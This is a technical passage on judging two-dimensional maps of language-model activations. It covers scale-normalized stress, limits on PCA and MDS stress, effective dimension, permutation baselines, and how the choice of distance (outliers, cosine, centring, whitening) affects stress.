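In their third experiment, Smelser and colleagues rescored maps from a survey of mapping methods by Espadoto and colleagues, which had used normalized stress. The maps covered 16 datasets and five methods: MDS, t-SNE, UMAP, Isomap and LLE (locally linear embedding, which describes each point as a mixture of its neighbours). MDS came first on every dataset under both measures, but the order of the other four changed on every dataset. t-SNE was last on 12 of the 16 datasets under normalized stress. Under scale-normalized stress, it was second on 12 and third on the other four. (The paper's text gives both shares as 80%, but its tables show 12 of 16, which is 75%.) LLE was last on 11 datasets under scale-normalized stress.

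Both rankings used the same maps, so t-SNE's poor result came largely from the size of its maps. UMAP never ranks ahead of t-SNE in the corrected ranking, although it is commonly believed to preserve large distances better. Second place among these five methods is only a modest achievement for t-SNE, though, because MDS is the only one that tries to match all the distances directly. The rank also does not show how far the t-SNE maps were behind those of MDS.

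### The assumed correct order

Smelser and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons with MDS and with random maps depend on an assumption about which method should score best. They call it plausible that a method designed to optimize a quantity should score best on it, but say that a better-grounded experiment could test the measures. They also note that they used few methods and datasets, and did not examine how the methods' settings and starting positions affect the results.

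The assumption that MDS must beat PCA is the weakest, because MDS can stop at a poor map and a good measure should reveal this. The assumption that t-SNE must beat random dots is also doubtful. In the 2024 experiments, scale-normalized stress ranked random dots ahead of t-SNE in 8.3% of trials. t-SNE is not designed to preserve large distances, so on some datasets it may actually do worse than random dots on this measure.

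A score that describes a map's layout must stay the same when the map is resized. The formula for normalized stress can give two sizes of the same map different scores, which is reason enough to correct for size, whatever order is expected. The experiments show that the differences are large enough to change published rankings.

### Other ways to remove size

A peer reviewer suggested that Smelser and colleagues use a simpler correction, dividing the original distances by the largest original distance and the map distances by the largest map distance. Both lists then have a maximum of 1, so the map's size no longer affects the stress. But the map's scaling then depends only on the two dots farthest apart, and mapping methods sometimes place a stray dot far from the rest.

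Suppose 100 activations form two tight groups of 50 at distance 1, and one more activation lies at distance 1 from both groups. A map draws the groups correctly but puts the extra dot at distance 3 from them. Dividing by the largest distance shrinks the gap between the groups to a third of its true size, which gives a normalized stress of 0.65. Multiplying the map's distances by the best factor, 0.82, keeps the 2,500 distances between the groups nearly right and gives a scale-normalized stress of 0.34. In the experiments, random dots had lower stress than MDS in 4.6% of trials under the reviewer's correction and in none under scale-normalized stress.

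Measures based on the order of distances also avoid the problem, because enlarging a map never changes which of two distances is longer. Rank correlation therefore stays the same, and so does non-metric stress, because its fitted values grow with the map. In the table above, non-metric stress has fewer surprising results than scale-normalized stress. Smelser and colleagues still recommend scale-normalized stress, mainly because it is easy to explain and to add to existing programs.

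Ranks don't show how much larger one distance is than another. In Takaeda's benchmark, which uses artificial data with a known layout, a map could have a high rank correlation over all pairs even though it had shrunk one cluster about 93-fold relative to the rest of the map. Takaeda's company makes one of the eight methods in the benchmark, but this point does not depend on which method performs best. Stress does respond to proportions, although a sum over all pairs gives little weight to errors inside a small cluster.

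Ranks have a further weakness for network drawings, where distances are whole numbers of steps, so many pairs are tied. On a second collection of 1,115 networks, Ahmed and colleagues found the expected order in 94.7% of cases with scale-normalized stress, 85.7% with non-metric stress and 55.2% with the rank correlation.

### PCA maps are always too small

PCA maps need separate treatment because their size is not arbitrary. Projection never lengthens a distance, so a PCA map's normalized stress is related to its explained variance, V.

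The link comes from a fact about squared distances. Added up over all pairs, they equal N times the total squared spread of the points around their average. This is true of the activations and also of the dots on the map, so for a PCA map

V = Σ e² / Σ d²

An upper limit on stress follows from e never being longer than d. For each pair,

(d − e)² = d² − e² − 2e(d − e)

and the last term only subtracts, since e and d − e are both at least zero. So (d − e)² is at most d² − e². Adding up all the pairs and dividing by Σ d² shows that the squared stress is at most 1 − V.

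For the lower limit, set a = 1 in the expanded formula, which gives a squared stress of 1 + V − 2 Σ de / Σ d². A cosine is never greater than 1, so Σ de is at most √(Σ d² · Σ e²), which equals √V · Σ d². The squared stress is therefore at least 1 + V − 2√V, or (1 − √V)². Together the two limits are

1 − √V ≤ normalized stress ≤ √(1 − V)

If the first two components explain 20% of the variance, √V is 0.447, and normalized stress lies between 0.55 and 0.89 for any activations.

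The stress would reach the lower limit if the projection shortened every distance in the same proportion. The activations would then have the same shape as their flat map, so PCA would have kept all their variance and V would be 1. The stress approaches the upper limit when nearly all the distances that count most in it are either fully preserved or reduced to zero, as with a large group that has a few extreme outliers, some along the map's axes and others at right angles to them.

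The lower limit on a PCA map's normalized stress is above zero only because the map is too small. Enlarging the map by its best factor, which lies between 1 and 1/√V, reduces the lower limit to zero but leaves the upper limit at √(1 − V). With 20% explained variance (V = 0.2), the best factor could be as high as 2.24, and scale-normalized stress could be anywhere from 0 to 0.89. Much of a PCA map's normalized stress may therefore come from its small size, which a reader would never notice.

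This explains PCA's odd results in the table. Under normalized stress, PCA beat MDS in only 4.2% of trials at the original size, partly because its maps were too small, but in 83.3% after tenfold enlargement. The total Σ e² on a PCA map is never greater than on the map with the lowest possible stress, and the formulas above imply that the PCA map always scores at least as well as that map after such an enlargement. MDS is therefore more certain to lose this comparison the closer its map comes to the lowest possible stress.

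### Explained variance and stress measure different things

PCA chooses the plane that maximizes Σ e², the sum of the squared distances between points on the map. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014), a survey of linear methods, distinguishes this aim from fitting the distances themselves by least squares, which is the fit that stress measures. Stress compares the distances pair by pair, so unlike explained variance, it depends on which pairs lost distance in the projection.

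Two maps can have the same explained variance but different stress. For example, four activations at distance 1 from one another form a tetrahedron, which spreads equally in all directions. Every plane therefore keeps 67% of the variance, and PCA can return any of them. One plane shows the activations as a square with sides of 0.71 and diagonals of 1, while another shows a triangle with the fourth dot in the middle. When each map is resized to minimize its stress, the stress is 0.169 for the square and 0.259 for the triangle.

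High explained variance guarantees low stress. At 96%, neither form of stress can exceed 0.2, and at 99% neither can exceed 0.1. But when explained variance is low, it constrains stress very little once the map has its best size. De Bodt and colleagues' PCA map of Wikipedia paragraphs kept 6.6% of the variance, so its normalized stress is between 0.74 and 0.97. Its scale-normalized stress could be well below 0.74, but computing it requires the distances themselves.

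## How low stress can go in two dimensions, and what counts as low

Whether a scale-normalized stress of 0.4 is good or bad depends on the activations. If they vary mostly along two or three directions, a flat map should have much lower stress. If there are thousands of them and they vary about equally along hundreds of directions, even the best flat map has a stress slightly above 0.4. The distances between such activations are almost all the same, and many points in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. Chari and Pachter raise this objection to flat maps of cells in biology.

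### Why distances become nearly equal

If the D coordinates of an activation are independent random numbers with the same spread, the squared distance between two such activations is a sum of D terms, one for each coordinate. This sum grows in proportion to D, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √D, because large and small terms partly offset one another. The distances therefore become more alike, relative to their average, as D increases. For coordinates with a normal distribution (the bell curve), the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2D) of their average, which is 7% for 100 coordinates and 1.1% for 4,096.

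The same thing happens to lengths. The squared length of a vector of n independent standard normal numbers rarely differs from n by more than a small multiple of √n, a fact that Larsen and Nelson (2014) use in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*. Nearly all such vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between two of these vectors is close to √2 times the shell's radius. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, confirmed that activations lie in a thin shell in 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. But equal lengths don't guarantee equal distances, because activations on a shell can form groups or lie around a ring.

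Activations escape this effect when they vary much more along some directions than along others. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be their variances along the principal components. The participation ratio measures how evenly the components share the variance:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) explains that the participation ratio equals the number of coordinates when every direction has the same variance, and 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction. It is therefore a natural definition of effective dimension. For normally distributed activations, it replaces D in the formula above, so the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2 × participation ratio) of their average. With 4,096 coordinates but a participation ratio of 10, the standard deviation is more than 20% of the average, compared with about 1% if D were 4,096.

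The participation ratio also limits how much of the variance the first two principal components can explain together. They explain at most √(2 / participation ratio), which is 45% for a ratio of 10 and 17% for a ratio of 70.

### Effective dimension in language models

Recent measurements of the participation ratio are far below the number of coordinates. Oskin trained small models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, in which the ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Guda compared activations across sets of prompts in much larger models, after removing the direction that corresponds to the token the model is about to predict. For prompts that call for a one-token answer, the ratio was in single digits and did not grow with the width of the model. After Guda also removed the strongest directions, the remaining variation had ratios between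 28 and 64. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of a related quantity, the intrinsic dimension, mostly between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

Other definitions give very different numbers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found an effective rank of about 90% of the full width for the residual stream, which would be about 3,700 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 60% for attention outputs. Their measure takes the square roots of the variances, converts them to shares of the total, and computes the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Taking square roots gives weak directions more weight. If one of 4,096 directions has a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 26, but the effective rank is about 4,000. Wang and colleagues also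 excluded extremely long activations, which would have inflated the variance along a few directions.

For stress, the participation ratio is the more relevant of the two, because distances are computed from squared differences and the weak directions contribute little to them. The model's predictions may still depend on those directions. Wang and colleagues had to keep 97% of the residual stream's dimensions to recover 99% of the model's predictive performance. A map could show every distance almost perfectly and still omit much of what the model uses.

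Effective dimension also varies from layer to layer, and the pattern is not always the same. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) counted how many principal components it takes to rebuild vectors inside the MLPs of 58 models so that they point in almost their original direction, with an average cosine of 0.99. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available components than the outer layers, and many of the exceptions were small models. This is the opposite of Oskin's pattern, but Kim measured a different vector and defined dimension differently. A randomly initialized copy of one model needed about 91% of the width and lacked the peak in the middle, so the pattern comes from training.

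The middle layers of some models have an effective dimension close to 1. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in these layers when a few coordinates take huge values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models without such values, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components. A map of a layer dominated by one or two coordinates has low stress almost automatically, but shows little apart from those coordinates.

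The choice of text matters as much as the choice of layer. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took 10,000 activations at a time from Qwen3-8B and varied only how many different nouns they came from, between 1 and 10,000. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours. The estimate describes how one word varies with its context if the neighbourhood is small enough to contain only occurrences of the same noun, and the spread of the whole vocabulary if the neighbourhood is larger. With N activations and neighbourhoods of k activations, the shift from the first to the second begins at N/k different nouns. Prepositions had a higher estimated dimension than nouns when Osman and colleagues matched the two classes for word frequency and number of different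 words, but a lower one before matching.

A more serious problem with neighbour-based estimates is that they don't track the true intrinsic dimension across layers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as nearly all network layers do. Yet almost every study finds that the estimates rise in the early layers, which a constant bias could not explain. This matters less for judging stress, because the estimates are calculated from ratios between neighbour distances and so still describe how unequal the shortest distances are.

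An estimate of how low stress could go should therefore use the participation ratio computed from the activations on the map, not a published figure. For N activations, this ratio is at most N − 1.

### The lowest stress when all distances are equal

In the extreme case, all original distances are exactly 1. The formula for scale-normalized stress then depends only on the map:

squared scale-normalized stress = 1 − (average of e)² / (average of e²)

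In the best map, the distances between dots are as nearly equal as possible, which means the largest average distance for a given average squared distance. Buja, Logan and colleagues (1994), in *Inequalities and Positive-Definite Functions Arising from a Problem in Multidimensional Scaling*, solved this problem exactly for an unlimited number of points. In a plane, the best arrangement is a disc of radius 1 in which the number of dots at distance ρ from the centre is proportional to ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Spreading points evenly over a sphere and projecting them straight down onto a plane gives the same arrangement. The dots are densest near the rim, but some lie in the middle.

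The globe makes the stress easy to calculate. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are on average 4/3 apart, and their average squared distance is 2. The line between them is equally likely to point in any direction. Flattening it onto the floor multiplies its length by the sine of its angle to the vertical, which averages π/4, and the squared sine averages 2/3. On the map, then:

average of e = 4/3 × π/4 = π/3

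average of e² = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

lowest scale-normalized stress = √(1 − (π²/9) / (4/3)) = √(1 − π²/12) = 0.421

With fewer points the limit is lower, as the tetrahedron's 0.169 shows. The theorem also yields a limit for N points. If we pick two of N dots at random and allow the same dot twice, the distance is zero once in N times. Correcting both averages for this gives

scale-normalized stress ≥ √(1 − (π²/12) × N/(N − 1))

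The limit is at least 0.29 for 10 points, 0.40 for 50 and 0.420 for 1,000. Beyond a few hundred points, adding more hardly changes it.

Buja and colleagues also solved the problem for other numbers of dimensions. On a line, the best arrangement is an even spread over an interval, with a stress of 0.577. In three or more dimensions, the best arrangement is an even spread over the surface of a sphere, and in three dimensions its stress is exactly 1/3. Changing from a flat plot to a rotating three-dimensional one therefore lowers the limit only from 0.421 to 0.333.

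### Maps that carry no information

When all activations are equally far apart, stress does not depend on which dot stands for which activation. A program that scatters many dots at random over a disc gets a stress of 0.425, only 0.004 above the lowest possible value. A square gives 0.429, a ring gives 0.435, and a Gaussian cloud gives 0.463 because its dots are dense in the middle and thin out towards the edge. Dots in three tight clumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle give 0.577, so false clusters raise stress clearly, while a false ring raises it very little.

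Maps can show false rings. In *Artefactual Structure from Least-Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, Hughes and Lowe drew 1,000 random points from cubes with 5, 10, 30 and 100 dimensions and mapped each set from fifty starting placements, keeping the best result. When they minimized ordinary stress, the maps showed no patterns or clusters. When they minimized a variant called SStress, which compares squared distances, the dots gathered in a ring. The ring was clear from 10 dimensions upwards and became sharper as the number of dimensions increased. Hughes and Lowe also show mathematically that SStress favours a ring for structureless high-dimensional data. Researchers who see activations in a circle should check which of the two functions their program minimized.

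Real distances are never exactly equal, so a map has something to convey. To see how much of it the stress reflects, take any finished map and give each activation another activation's dot at random. The layout stays the same, but the map no longer says anything about the activations. Its stress is then close to

√(1 − A × B)

where A = (average of d)² / (average of d²), and B is the same fraction for the map distances e. A simulation by Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, agrees with this formula. Borg compared 10,000 pairs of unrelated random layouts of 100 points in a square. The average cosine between their lists of distances was 0.816, exactly what the formula predicts, and it corresponds to a stress of 0.58.

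The next table shows the formula's results for a large Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in a given number of dimensions. It compares a projection of the cloud onto a plane with the same picture after the dots are shuffled.

| Dimensions of the cloud | Standard deviation of distances, relative to average | Stress of a flat projection | Stress after shuffling the dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.273 | 0.577 |
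| 5 | 32% | 0.364 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.418 | 0.503 |
| 25 | 14% | 0.446 | 0.480 |
| 70 | 8% | 0.457 | 0.469 |
| 4,096 | 1% | 0.463 | 0.463 |

As the number of dimensions grows, the stress of the real projection rises and that of the meaningless one falls, until the two are equal. At 70 dimensions, roughly the participation ratio that Oskin measured at the last layer, they differ by 0.012. MDS can reach somewhat lower stress than a projection, but when all the original distances are equal, it lowers stress only from 0.463 to 0.421, and scattering the dots at random in a disc achieves nearly all of that reduction. A drop in stress of a few hundredths may therefore mean only that the program has spread the dots out more evenly.

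Activations rarely spread equally in all directions, and PCA picks out the directions in which they spread most. A cloud with two dominant directions and many weak ones allows a better two-dimensional map than the table suggests for its participation ratio.

### Random projections and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

A random linear projection chooses k directions without looking at the data and keeps only the activations' positions along them. It multiplies each distance by a factor that depends on how the line between the two activations happens to lie. If the effective dimension is high, these lines point in so many different directions that the factors vary like the length of a vector of k independent normal numbers. The scale-normalized stress follows from the average length of such a vector:

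√(1 − (average length)² / k), which is roughly 1/√(2k)

For k = 2, the squared average length is π/2, so the stress is √(1 − π/4) = 0.463. The next table compares the stress of random projections with the lowest possible stress for many equally distant points, calculated from the result of Buja and colleagues.

| Dimensions kept | Random projection | Lowest possible for equal distances |
|---|---|---|
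| 1 | 0.603 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.421 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.050 |

Stress falls slowly as dimensions are added. Halving it takes about four times as many dimensions, and a random projection needs about 50 to reach 0.1.

The best-known theorem about such projections is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any N points and any error ε below one half, it guarantees a map that keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε and uses a number of dimensions proportional to (log N)/ε². This number does not depend on how many coordinates the points originally had. Larsen and Nelson proved that for some sets of points no linear map can do better.

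Low stress requires fewer dimensions because stress averages over the pairs and can stay low even if a few distances are badly wrong, so log N drops out. A number of dimensions proportional to 1/ε² is enough for a stress of ε, however many points there are. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Dimensionality Reduction for Practical Measures* (Bartal, Fandina and Larsen, 2021) proves that no method, linear or not, can improve on this rate for every set of points. The proof is a counting argument over a huge family of point sets, each of which encodes a long string of yes-or-no choices in its distances. If a point set has a low-stress map into k dimensions, one can describe the set by the rounded positions of the map's dots, which give most of the choices, and a separate record of the rest. With too few dimensions there are fewer possible descriptions than point sets, so some of the sets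 cannot have a low-stress map.

Both theorems show that difficult sets of points exist, but not that a language model's activations form one. PCA can do much better than a random projection if a few directions hold most of the variance. The theorems also give only rates, with unspecified constants, so they don't provide a useful numerical bound on stress in two dimensions. The floor of 0.421 provides one for points that are all equally far apart.

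### The customary grades

Users of MDS have long judged stress by fixed cutoffs. Kruskal's 1964 scale runs from "perfect" at 0 to "poor" above 0.20. In 1968 Louis Guttman proposed a single limit of 0.15. Borg cites later textbook rules that are just as strict, such as seldom accepting a stress above 0.10. Ecologists often use the scale in PRIMER-e's *5.3 Diagnostics*, part of the manual for a statistics program. On this scale, a map with stress below 0.05 is excellent, below 0.1 is good and below 0.2 is potentially useful. Above 0.3, the dots are placed almost arbitrarily.

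Every map of thousands of nearly equidistant activations fails these standards, but they were set for other formulas and other data. Kruskal's grades are for non-metric stress, which can be much lower than scale-normalized stress for the same map. Guttman's limit of 0.15 is for the coefficient of alienation, a related measure of misfit, although many people now apply it to stress.

The ecologists' scale is also for non-metric stress, computed from tables of how much sites differ in their species. The manual's main example has 19 sites in an English estuary and a stress of 0.05. PRIMER-e's *5.8 Further nMDS/mMDS developments* explains that some pairs of sites in such data share no species and so receive the highest possible value of 100, however different the sites are otherwise. Using only the order of the values, as non-metric stress does, makes sense for a measure with an upper limit like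 this, but Euclidean distances between activations have no such limit.

One of the manual's figures does apply to activations. PRIMER-e reports that the random positions from which its program starts have a stress of 0.35 to 0.45, close to the values calculated above for meaningless scatters.

The number of points also makes it harder to judge whether stress is low. Borg made two-dimensional MDS maps from random numbers instead of distances and gives their average stress over 1,000 repetitions for each number of points. Interval MDS, in the last column, can rescale the original distances and add a constant to them.

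| Number of points | Non-metric MDS | Interval MDS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.298 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

Six points with random distances get an average non-metric stress of 0.060, which meets all the rules except the strictest grades. With so few points, the program can nearly always find positions that put the 15 distances in almost the right order. A stress of 0.19 is no better than chance for 10 points but far better than chance for 100. As the number of points grows, the average stress for random distances should level off near 0.421, because random distances contain no information about which pairs belong close together and the program can do little more than spread the points evenly.

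An accurate map can also have high stress. Borg placed between 6 and 100 points at random in a square, added errors to the distances between them, and measured how well MDS recovered the original layout. Adding points raised the stress but improved the recovery. With 20 points and errors that varied about as much as the distances, interval MDS had an average stress of 0.182, which fails the 0.15 rule, but the cosine between the map's distances and the true ones was 0.970, compared with 0.820 for unrelated layouts. MDS fits only 40 coordinates to 190 distances when there are 20 points, so many of the errors cancel out.

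This argument applies only partly to activations. Borg's points lay in a plane, and everything that did not fit on the map was noise. When a cloud of activations has an effective dimension of 30, most of what does not fit is real variation that the model may use. We can't distinguish the two cases from the stress alone.

For such reasons Borg, Patrick Groenen and Patrick Mair reject fixed limits. They think a judgment should consider the number of points, the number of dimensions, the type of MDS and the amount of error in the data. They also advise checking whether a few points cause most of the stress, whether new data produce the same map, and whether its pattern agrees with a theory of the subject. At least one study of how language models represent emotions also declines to use the old thresholds.

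### Comparing with random and permuted data

Researchers can compare the stress of their map with the stress of maps made from data that lack the structure in question, instead of using a fixed limit. The choice of comparison data matters more than the number of repetitions. In testing the effect of rotating vectors inside a model, Oskin faced a similar choice and argues that a generic comparison is uninformative and that the random version should match the real one in every respect except the one under test. Three comparisons are useful for a map, ranging from easy to hard to pass.

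The easiest baseline is to shuffle the dots on the finished map. This works for t-SNE and UMAP as well as MDS, and the formula √(1 − A × B) gives the resulting stress directly, so no new maps are needed. If a map's stress is not lower than this value, the map preserves no information about the distances, at least none that stress can detect.

A harder comparison shuffles the original distance table, so that each distance is assigned to a random pair of points, and uses MDS to make a new map. For ordinary MDS data, the randomstress() function in the R package smacof does something similar with random numbers. This test is still too easy for activations, because the distances between real points obey geometric rules that shuffling destroys. For example, two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. Even a shapeless cloud can therefore be mapped with lower stress than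 its shuffled table. With 10 equal dimensions and many points, a flat projection of the cloud has a stress of 0.418, while the best map of the shuffled table would have a stress of about 0.466.

The most demanding of the three keeps the overall shape of the cloud. It consists of these steps:

1. Compute all the principal components of the activations and each activation's position along every component.
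2. Within each component, shuffle the positions among the activations, using a different random order each time.
3. Convert the result back to the original coordinates, if the chosen distance requires it, and compute a new distance table.
4. Make a map with the same method, settings and number of random starts as for the real data, and record its stress.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 99 times.

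Shuffling preserves the variance along each component, so the participation ratio and explained variance don't change. It mostly removes clusters, rings and other patterns that depend on several components together. If the map of the real activations has lower stress than maps of the shuffled data, the activations fit on a plane better than expected from their variances alone. If it doesn't, its stress reflects only how unequal the variances are. The activations may still have clusters, because clusters in many dimensions can be as hard to flatten as a shapeless cloud.

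The comparison can be turned into a test by calculating a p-value: the number of shuffled maps with stress as low as the real one, plus 1, divided by the total number of shuffled maps plus 1. If none of 99 shuffled maps has stress that low, the p-value is 0.01. Activations from neighbouring tokens of the same text resemble one another, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Averaging the activations over each text first, or using one token per text, avoids this problem.

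The size of the difference matters as much as the test result, because chance values hardly vary when there are many points. In Borg's simulations with 100 points, non-metric stress averaged 0.396 for random data, and only 5% of the maps scored below 0.394. A map with a stress of 0.39 would pass the test easily, although it would be barely more accurate than a map of random numbers.

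## Which distance between activations is being preserved

Stress measures how closely a map matches a table of distances, so a low stress doesn't show that the table uses the right kind of distance. Most maps of activations start from straight-line distances or angles, and several critics argue that neither necessarily reflects the differences that affect the model's behavior. The choice of distance also has a large effect on the score. In the example below, the same layout has a stress of 0.07 under one distance and 0.99 under another.

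### A few very long activations

Ning and colleagues measured the length of activations, meaning their distance from zero, at each position in a text. In the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's activation was far longer than those after it. The special marker that begins LLaMA's texts is not the only cause, because the vast majority of tokens in the model's vocabulary also produced very long activations when given to it on their own. Earlier research found that these activations serve partly as a constant term in the model's calculations. A map made by feeding in words one at a time, with no marker in front, therefore shows unusual activations.

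An artificial example shows what one such activation can do to stress. Take 100 activations that are all at distance 1 from one another, and one more at distance 100 from each of them. They have 4,950 short distances and 100 long ones:

Σ d² = 4,950 × 1² + 100 × 100² = 1,004,950

Now draw a map with the first 100 dots on a single spot and the last dot 100 units away. The long distances are all correct. The short ones are all 0 instead of 1:

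normalized stress = √(4,950 / 1,004,950) = 0.070

This map rates as good on the ecologists' scale, although it shows 100 different activations as a single dot. Rescaling the map would not lower its stress, because it is already at the size that minimizes stress. PCA gives nearly the same picture, and its first two components explain 99.5% of the variance. Even the best arrangement of the 100 dots would lower the stress only to about 0.03.

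Real structure can disappear from the map in the same way. If the 100 activations formed two tight groups of 50, one unit apart, a map that merged the groups would have a stress of 0.05 with the distant activation included and 1 without it.

Ning and colleagues left the first token out of many of their maps. In others they scaled every activation to length 1, which let them keep it. The effect of scaling depends on where zero lies, which a distance table doesn't show. Suppose the 100 ordinary activations have length 0.71 and lie at right angles to one another and to the long one. After scaling, all 101 have length 1 and any two are 1.41 apart.

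| Preparation | Stress with the 100 dots on one spot | Lower limit for any flat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Long activation removed | 1 | 0.41 |
| All activations scaled to length 1 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Either remedy shows that the map is bad. Removing the long activation leaves all the other distances unchanged. Scaling keeps every activation, but it changes the other distances too and discards any information in the lengths. Ning and colleagues needed scaling for a different reason when they put several layers on one map: activations grow longer from layer to layer, so the later layers would otherwise have dominated the map. In their maps of position in the text, scaling made almost no difference for GPT-2 and gave a slightly clearer picture for LLaMA.

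### Cosine distance and the choice of zero

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations, and cosine distance is 1 minus that number. It ignores length altogether. For activations of length 1, it is half the squared straight-line distance:

(straight-line distance)² = 2 × (1 − cosine)

Cosine distance is awkward for stress because dots cannot always reproduce it, in any number of dimensions. Three activations in a plane at angles of 0°, 45° and 90° have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two. No three dots can have these distances, because the route through the middle dot would be shorter than the direct line, so even the best map of these activations has some metric stress. Using √(2 − 2 × cosine) avoids the problem because it is the straight-line distance between activations after each is scaled to length 1. Non-metric stress is the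 same for both distances because they put the pairs in the same order.

A good reason to ignore length is that most current language models normalize the activation before attention and before the MLP, which removes most of the effect of its length. Length still has some influence on later layers, because adding an output of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

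The weakness of cosine distance is that it depends on the position of zero. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves all straight-line distances unchanged but changes the angles between them. The example can be changed so that the 100 ordinary activations share a part of length 10, at right angles to everything else, and the long activation is slightly shorter, which keeps it at distance 100. The cosine between any two ordinary activations then rises from 0 to 0.995, and after scaling they are only 0.10 apart. The stress of the map that puts all 100 dots on one spot falls from 0.99 to 0.44.

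Researchers can remove such a common part by centring, which means subtracting the average activation from each one. Yao, Li and Liu note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that adding a constant vector to all the activations no longer affects cosines after this step. But very long activations distort the average. In the original example, which has no common part, centring all 101 activations raises the cosine between two ordinary ones from 0 to 0.66, entirely because of the long one. Removing long activations before centring is safer.

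Centring also makes each cosine depend on which other activations the researcher collected, because it subtracts the average of the whole set. The model doesn't use that average. Its normalization step measures length from a fixed zero, so the shared component that centring removes may affect the model's calculations.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. With C as the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened distance between x and y is

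d = √( (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y) )

The same distance can be computed by dividing each activation's position along every principal component by the standard deviation along that component, then taking the straight-line distance between the rescaled activations. A few coordinates with huge values can no longer dominate the distances, but directions that contain little except noise now count as much as the strongest ones.

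Whitening also makes maps worse, because it raises the participation ratio to the number of dimensions. The distances become nearly equal, so no flat map can have low stress. If there are no more activations than coordinates and the covariance matrix C is computed from those same activations, all the whitened distances are normally exactly equal. For example, whitening 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates in this way turns any set of clusters into 1,000 equidistant points. Yao and colleagues cite a related result by Kornblith and colleagues, which shows that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear changes can't distinguish one set of activations from another when there are so few inputs. The covariance matrix should therefore come from a much larger sample than the activations on the map.

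We can't use stress to choose among these distances, so we need a reason based on the model. In the outlier example, the unprepared distances gave the lowest stress but hid the most, and whitening tends to raise stress whether or not it is appropriate.

### Can the next weights undo a change of distance?

The main objection to straight-line distance is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a layer produces activations with two coordinates, and the next layer computes 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Three of the activations are P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 2), so P's nearest neighbour is Q. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and reduce the weight on it from 3 to 0.3, the next layer computes the same results, but Q is now 10 units from P, and P's nearest neighbour is R.

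The same argument works for any invertible matrix A. If the activations change from h to Ah and the next weights from W to WA⁻¹, the product stays the same:

WA⁻¹ × Ah = Wh

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) applies this to the final activations of a language model. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final activation by a vector for that token. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the activations and a compensating one to the token vectors leaves every score unchanged. Training depends only on the probabilities computed from these scores, so it does not directly favor either version.

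Yao and colleagues group common measurements by which transformations of the activations leave them unchanged. Distances stay the same under shifts, rotations and reflections. Ratios of distances, nearest neighbours and the participation ratio stay the same under those transformations and under uniform resizing. Very few properties stay the same under every invertible linear transformation. One example is the number of independent directions the activations span. Scale-normalized stress depends only on ratios of distances, so rotating or uniformly resizing the activations doesn't affect it, but stretching them along one direction does.

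In practice, the relevant changes are those a real transformer can undo, and these differ between parts of the network. In the residual stream, normalization makes most changes impossible to undo. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides each activation by its root-mean-square value, which is proportional to its length. If a change A turns an activation h into Ah, RMSNorm uses the length of Ah instead of the length of h. The next weights can undo A, but they can correct the divisor only if A changes all lengths by the same factor, because otherwise the error varies between activations. The changes that meet this condition are rotations, reflections and uniform resizing, which are exactly the changes that don't affect scale-normalized stress.

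GPT-2 normalizes activations with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from each coordinate. Adding the same amount to every coordinate therefore doesn't change anything the model computes, although it can change the straight-line distance between two activations. Such shifts all lie along a single direction, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

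Other places in the model are less restricted. After normalizing, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and in many models one could move these factors into the next weights without changing any output. Distances between normalized activations, such as those the library mentioned earlier returns for the last layer, therefore depend on an arbitrary split of the scaling between the factors and the weights.

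Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the next weights can't undo a change that mixes the coordinates beforehand. But in the gated MLPs of models such as Llama, each neuron's value is a product of two numbers. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the weights that next multiply the neuron's value changes the distances between activations but not the model's output.

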